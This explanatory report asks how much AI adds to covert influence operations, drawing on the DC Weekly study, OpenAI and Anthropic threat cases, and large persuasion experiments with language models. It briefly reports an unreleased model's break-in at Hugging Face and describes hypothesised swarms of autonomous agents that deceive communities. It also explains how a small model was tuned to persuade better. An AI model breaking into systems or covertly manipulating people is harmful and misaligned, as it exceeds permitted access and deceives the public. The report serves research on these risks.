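Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new frameworks, to use alongside the Breakout Scale, for operations that rely on "relationship building and community integration". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, responds with a framework that covers three things the scale does not: exchanges between individual people and AI systems, the integration of fake accounts into communities, and information contained in the models themselves. The last matters because people who never see an operation's posts may still ask a chatbot about the subject.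 The paper applies the framework to cases the Breakout Scale handles poorly, and one of its goals is to assess uplift.

A wider framework needs evidence that is harder to get. Investigators can count platforms and news articles from public sources, but to judge whether a community has accepted a persona, they would need to know what its members think of the persona.

### How much did AI add?

OpenAI wrote in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) that its first five cases did not appear to have "meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" by using its models, and then cited their low Breakout ratings. The ratings cannot establish that claim, because an operation that reached a few hundred people with AI would still be in Category Two even if it would have reached nobody without it. A high rating doesn't show whether AI increased an operation's reach either. The local researchers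 and forged documents behind Dark Clark might have produced a Category Five rating even if the operators had written their own reports.

Fish Food offers a more direct clue, because some of its posts received tens of thousands of views while others generated in the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison is informal, but it holds the source of the text roughly constant.

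Controlled evidence is scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only nine of 86 papers on generative AI claimed to measure its impact. All nine used one-off surveys or laboratory experiments to test, for example, whether people could recognise AI-generated content or whether it affected their memory.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a real influence operation before and after it adopted AI. The operation was Russian and used DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copied sentences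 disappeared and because one of that day's articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. The site's output had slumped in the two months before it switched to AI, so they compared the AI period with the busier months before the slump to avoid exaggerating the effect. Even so, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI.

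The articles also covered a broader mix of subjects. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as its content is spread more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures variety within articles rather than across the site. The site was also using a wider range of sources by then.

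To test quality, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a random ten per period. Reading an article from either period made people substantially more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible whichever period the article came from. The operators had more than doubled their output without a detectable loss of quality.

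Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else had changed at DC Weekly when it adopted AI. They also did not measure how many people read the site, so their results show a gain in production but not whether reach grew too. The stories that spread furthest were carefully crafted inventions, and the rewritten news probably served mainly as a backdrop to them. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Category Five requires that sort of amplification. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the operation before OpenAI began publishing threat reports.

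Anthropic's 2026 cases show the same gap between production and reach. The company looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. LKM used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and set up more than 250 accounts to comment on them, but most of the content Anthropic identified got little visible engagement. In Bangladesh, one man used a custom program to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Neither operation is known to have had a readership to match its output.

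Google has found that hostile actors in general are using AI more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that AI had made them more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, the group was describing a shift to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy likewise found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger, but that the quality of their content remained low.

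The widest authentic reach in Anthropic's report came from state media, which already had audiences. Staff and contractors for outlets such as RT and Sputnik used Claude to turn source material into finished articles, captions and voiceover scripts. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

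## What does low reach say about the risk of AI persuasion?

A low rating on the Breakout Scale means that investigators found few signs that an operation's content reached people outside the operation. The rating doesn't measure how people who saw the content reacted.

Covert influence operations can have low reach even when the available models are persuasive, as was the case with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In October of that year, OpenAI reported no meaningful breakthroughs in operators' ability to "build viral audiences" with its models, and it placed every election-related operation it had disrupted in Category Two. A few months later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o argue about politics with British adults. The conversations moved people's opinions by an average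 of 8.6 points on a 100-point scale.

An operation's total effect on opinion is roughly the number of people who see its content multiplied by its average persuasive effect on each person. The ratings are evidence only about how many people see the content.

### Cheap text, scarce readers

Nimmo's team at OpenAI argues that AI makes content easier to produce but does not solve distribution. According to its October 2024 report, operators mostly used the models after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they published their articles and comments. A model could speed up the writing, but the operators still had to get the results in front of people. The deception in that report with the greatest reach on social media was a hoax about the use of AI, and OpenAI pointed out that the hoax did not use AI.

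The Fish Food operation allows a rough test of the argument. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The tweets' view counts varied enormously.

| | Least-viewed tweet | Most-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the account | 827 | Over 600,000 | About 725 |
| Views of the tweet | 57 | Over 150,000 | About 2,600 |
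| Views per 100 followers | 7 | About 25 | About 3.6 |

If views had risen in proportion to followers, the most-viewed tweet would have had about 41,000 views. Follower counts therefore seem to account for most of the gap, but something else raised the views another three- or fourfold. Perhaps other accounts shared the tweet, X's ranking system favoured it, or it was a better tweet, since the seven texts were not identical.

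ChatGPT wrote all seven tweets, so there is no human-written tweet to compare them with. The case shows that AI text is not enough to win an audience, but it may still have helped. Nobody knows how many views the same accounts would have had if the operators had written the tweets themselves. To find out, someone would have to post both kinds of text from the same accounts in random order. There are hints that some operators depend on the models. After OpenAI cut off the A2Z operation, the accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the 2024 election periods in the European Union, Britain and France.

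Operators seem to regard distribution as the hard part. The Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients, which included paid publication in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. In the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, according to a status report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. Dark Clark had a staffed research centre and got its stories into the press.

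### When people do pay attention

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 people rated their agreement with a political statement, held a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. The experiments covered 707 issues. On average, the conversations moved participants' final ratings 9.4 points towards the model's assigned side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This figure is a difference in average ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

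Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead. Conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52 per cent) more persuasive than its written message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. The 7-point figure is more relevant to most covert operations, which publish text for people to read, although a typical tweet is much shorter than 200 words. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

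The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. A prompt to use facts and evidence was 27 per cent more effective than a prompt only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which suggests that psychological profiles like those in the GoLaxy documents may be less useful than people fear. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate.

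Operators who want to avoid an AI company's scrutiny could use a small model that anyone can download, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Hackenburg and colleagues made this model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9.

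A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI by about 13.

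Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers held the AI to a human-like length and speed, with replies that averaged 51 words and took about a minute and a half. Without those limits, its replies had averaged 294 words and come almost instantly.

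A covert persona would probably have to accept similar limits, because an account that answers in seconds with 300 words of statistics looks like a bot. With those limits, the persona would lose AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but it would still argue as well as a coached elite debater, and one operator could run a great many such personas.

In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. That experiment comes closer to a field test than the others because people gave real money, but the conversations still took place within a study.

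Covert operations usually fail before any such conversation can start. The 2025 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they received a fixed fee if they completed two turns. They stayed for seven turns on average, so many seem to have found the discussion interesting, but they started it because they were paid. In the real world, people may not choose to hold long, demanding political discussions with a machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this the "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion.

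The two sets of figures help explain why so many operations fail despite using a persuasive technology. In the 2026 experiments, AI was just under three times as persuasive as an ordinary online worker. View counts for the Fish Food tweets differed by a factor of 2,600. The comparison is crude because reading a tweet differs from having a conversation, but it suggests an operator would gain far more from a popular account than from better arguments.

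### Could AI agents find their own audience?

If attention is what limits reach, making text easier to produce should change little. People have limited time to read, and operators compete for that time with everyone else who publishes online, many of whom now use AI too.

The opposing argument is that AI systems will soon distribute content as well. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms of collaborative, malicious AI agents", groups of AI systems that act on their own and imitate how people behave socially. These agents could spend months building a following, chat about football or gardening in the communities they join, and keep up thousands of private conversations. They could also agree with one another in public to make a fringe opinion look common. Operators might then no longer need a popular account or a willing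 editor to spread their content.

The two views are partly compatible. David Rand and Christopher Summerfield worked on both the swarms paper and the 2025 experiments. The swarms paper also calls the eventual impact "not predetermined". A follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, is about the risks for democracy and development in Africa, where Stop News and No Bell had been active.

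Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the view that attention will stay scarce. China's "cyber special operations" already resemble a swarm, although hundreds of people do most of the work. Hardly any of their posts drew a response. AI agents would be cheaper than these operators, but a shortage of staff does not seem to have caused the low response. To draw more of a response, the agents would have to be better at interesting people.

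The Fish Food operation used a simple form of coordination between personas. OpenAI found four Telegram channels that had posted comments generated in a single ChatGPT batch. Two of the posts quoted the other two, so the channels seemed to be responding to one another. Even so, the operation is not known to have reached the mainstream press.

The best evidence for the swarms argument comes from private conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have used AI to exchange messages with individual voters. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist, for example, took over his existing contacts, so it did not have to find an audience.

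A romance scam in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows another way to start such conversations. The scammers, who were probably in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he wanted to meet, and sent him to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT and automated personas continued the conversation and eventually demanded money. The scammers' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this.

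A political operation could copy this method, using advertisements to attract people and a chatbot to talk to them, but it would probably find it harder to keep their interest. The men who clicked on the scam's advertisements were hoping to meet someone. The scam could also make money from a few hundred of them, while an operation that wanted to swing a national election would usually need to persuade many thousands of people. The scammers had paid for their audience through conventional advertising, which OpenAI thought was a key reason for the engagement they got.

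The case for continued scarcity is therefore strong for public posts but weaker for private conversations, where the experiments found the largest effects and a Breakout rating could easily miss a success. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports describe no operation in which AI agents built a large audience by themselves.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four kinds of risk rated from low to critical. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

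The October 2024 threat report connected the operations' low impact to this framework. OpenAI wrote that the lack of breakthroughs in creating malware and building viral audiences was consistent with its assessment of GPT-4o. But it mentioned only the part of the assessment that covered the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, even though persuasion was also a tracked category at the time. Low reach would have been poor evidence about persuasion anyway, because even an extremely persuasive model cannot change the minds of people who never see what it writes.

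OpenAI removed persuasion six months later in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also left persuasion off a second list, which covers risks it would study further because they might qualify later.

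OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules against using its products to manipulate political views, its ban on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that OpenAI's o3 model had recommended restoring the persuasion category.

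The definition of severe harm largely excludes persuasion from the start, because a covert operation could change the result of an election without killing anyone or causing calculable economic damage. Difficulty in measuring persuasion is a less convincing reason to leave it out, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in tens of thousands of people.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing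 a model beforehand.

The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events that both involved hacking. One was a finding that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. The other was an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

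OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for reach, because a laboratory test cannot show whether an operation will find an audience. But OpenAI could measure persuasive effect before release with experiments like those of 2025 and 2026, and the results would show how much an operation might achieve if it did get people's attention. OpenAI also cannot monitor a model like the small Llama in the 2025 experiments, which operators could train for persuasion and run themselves.
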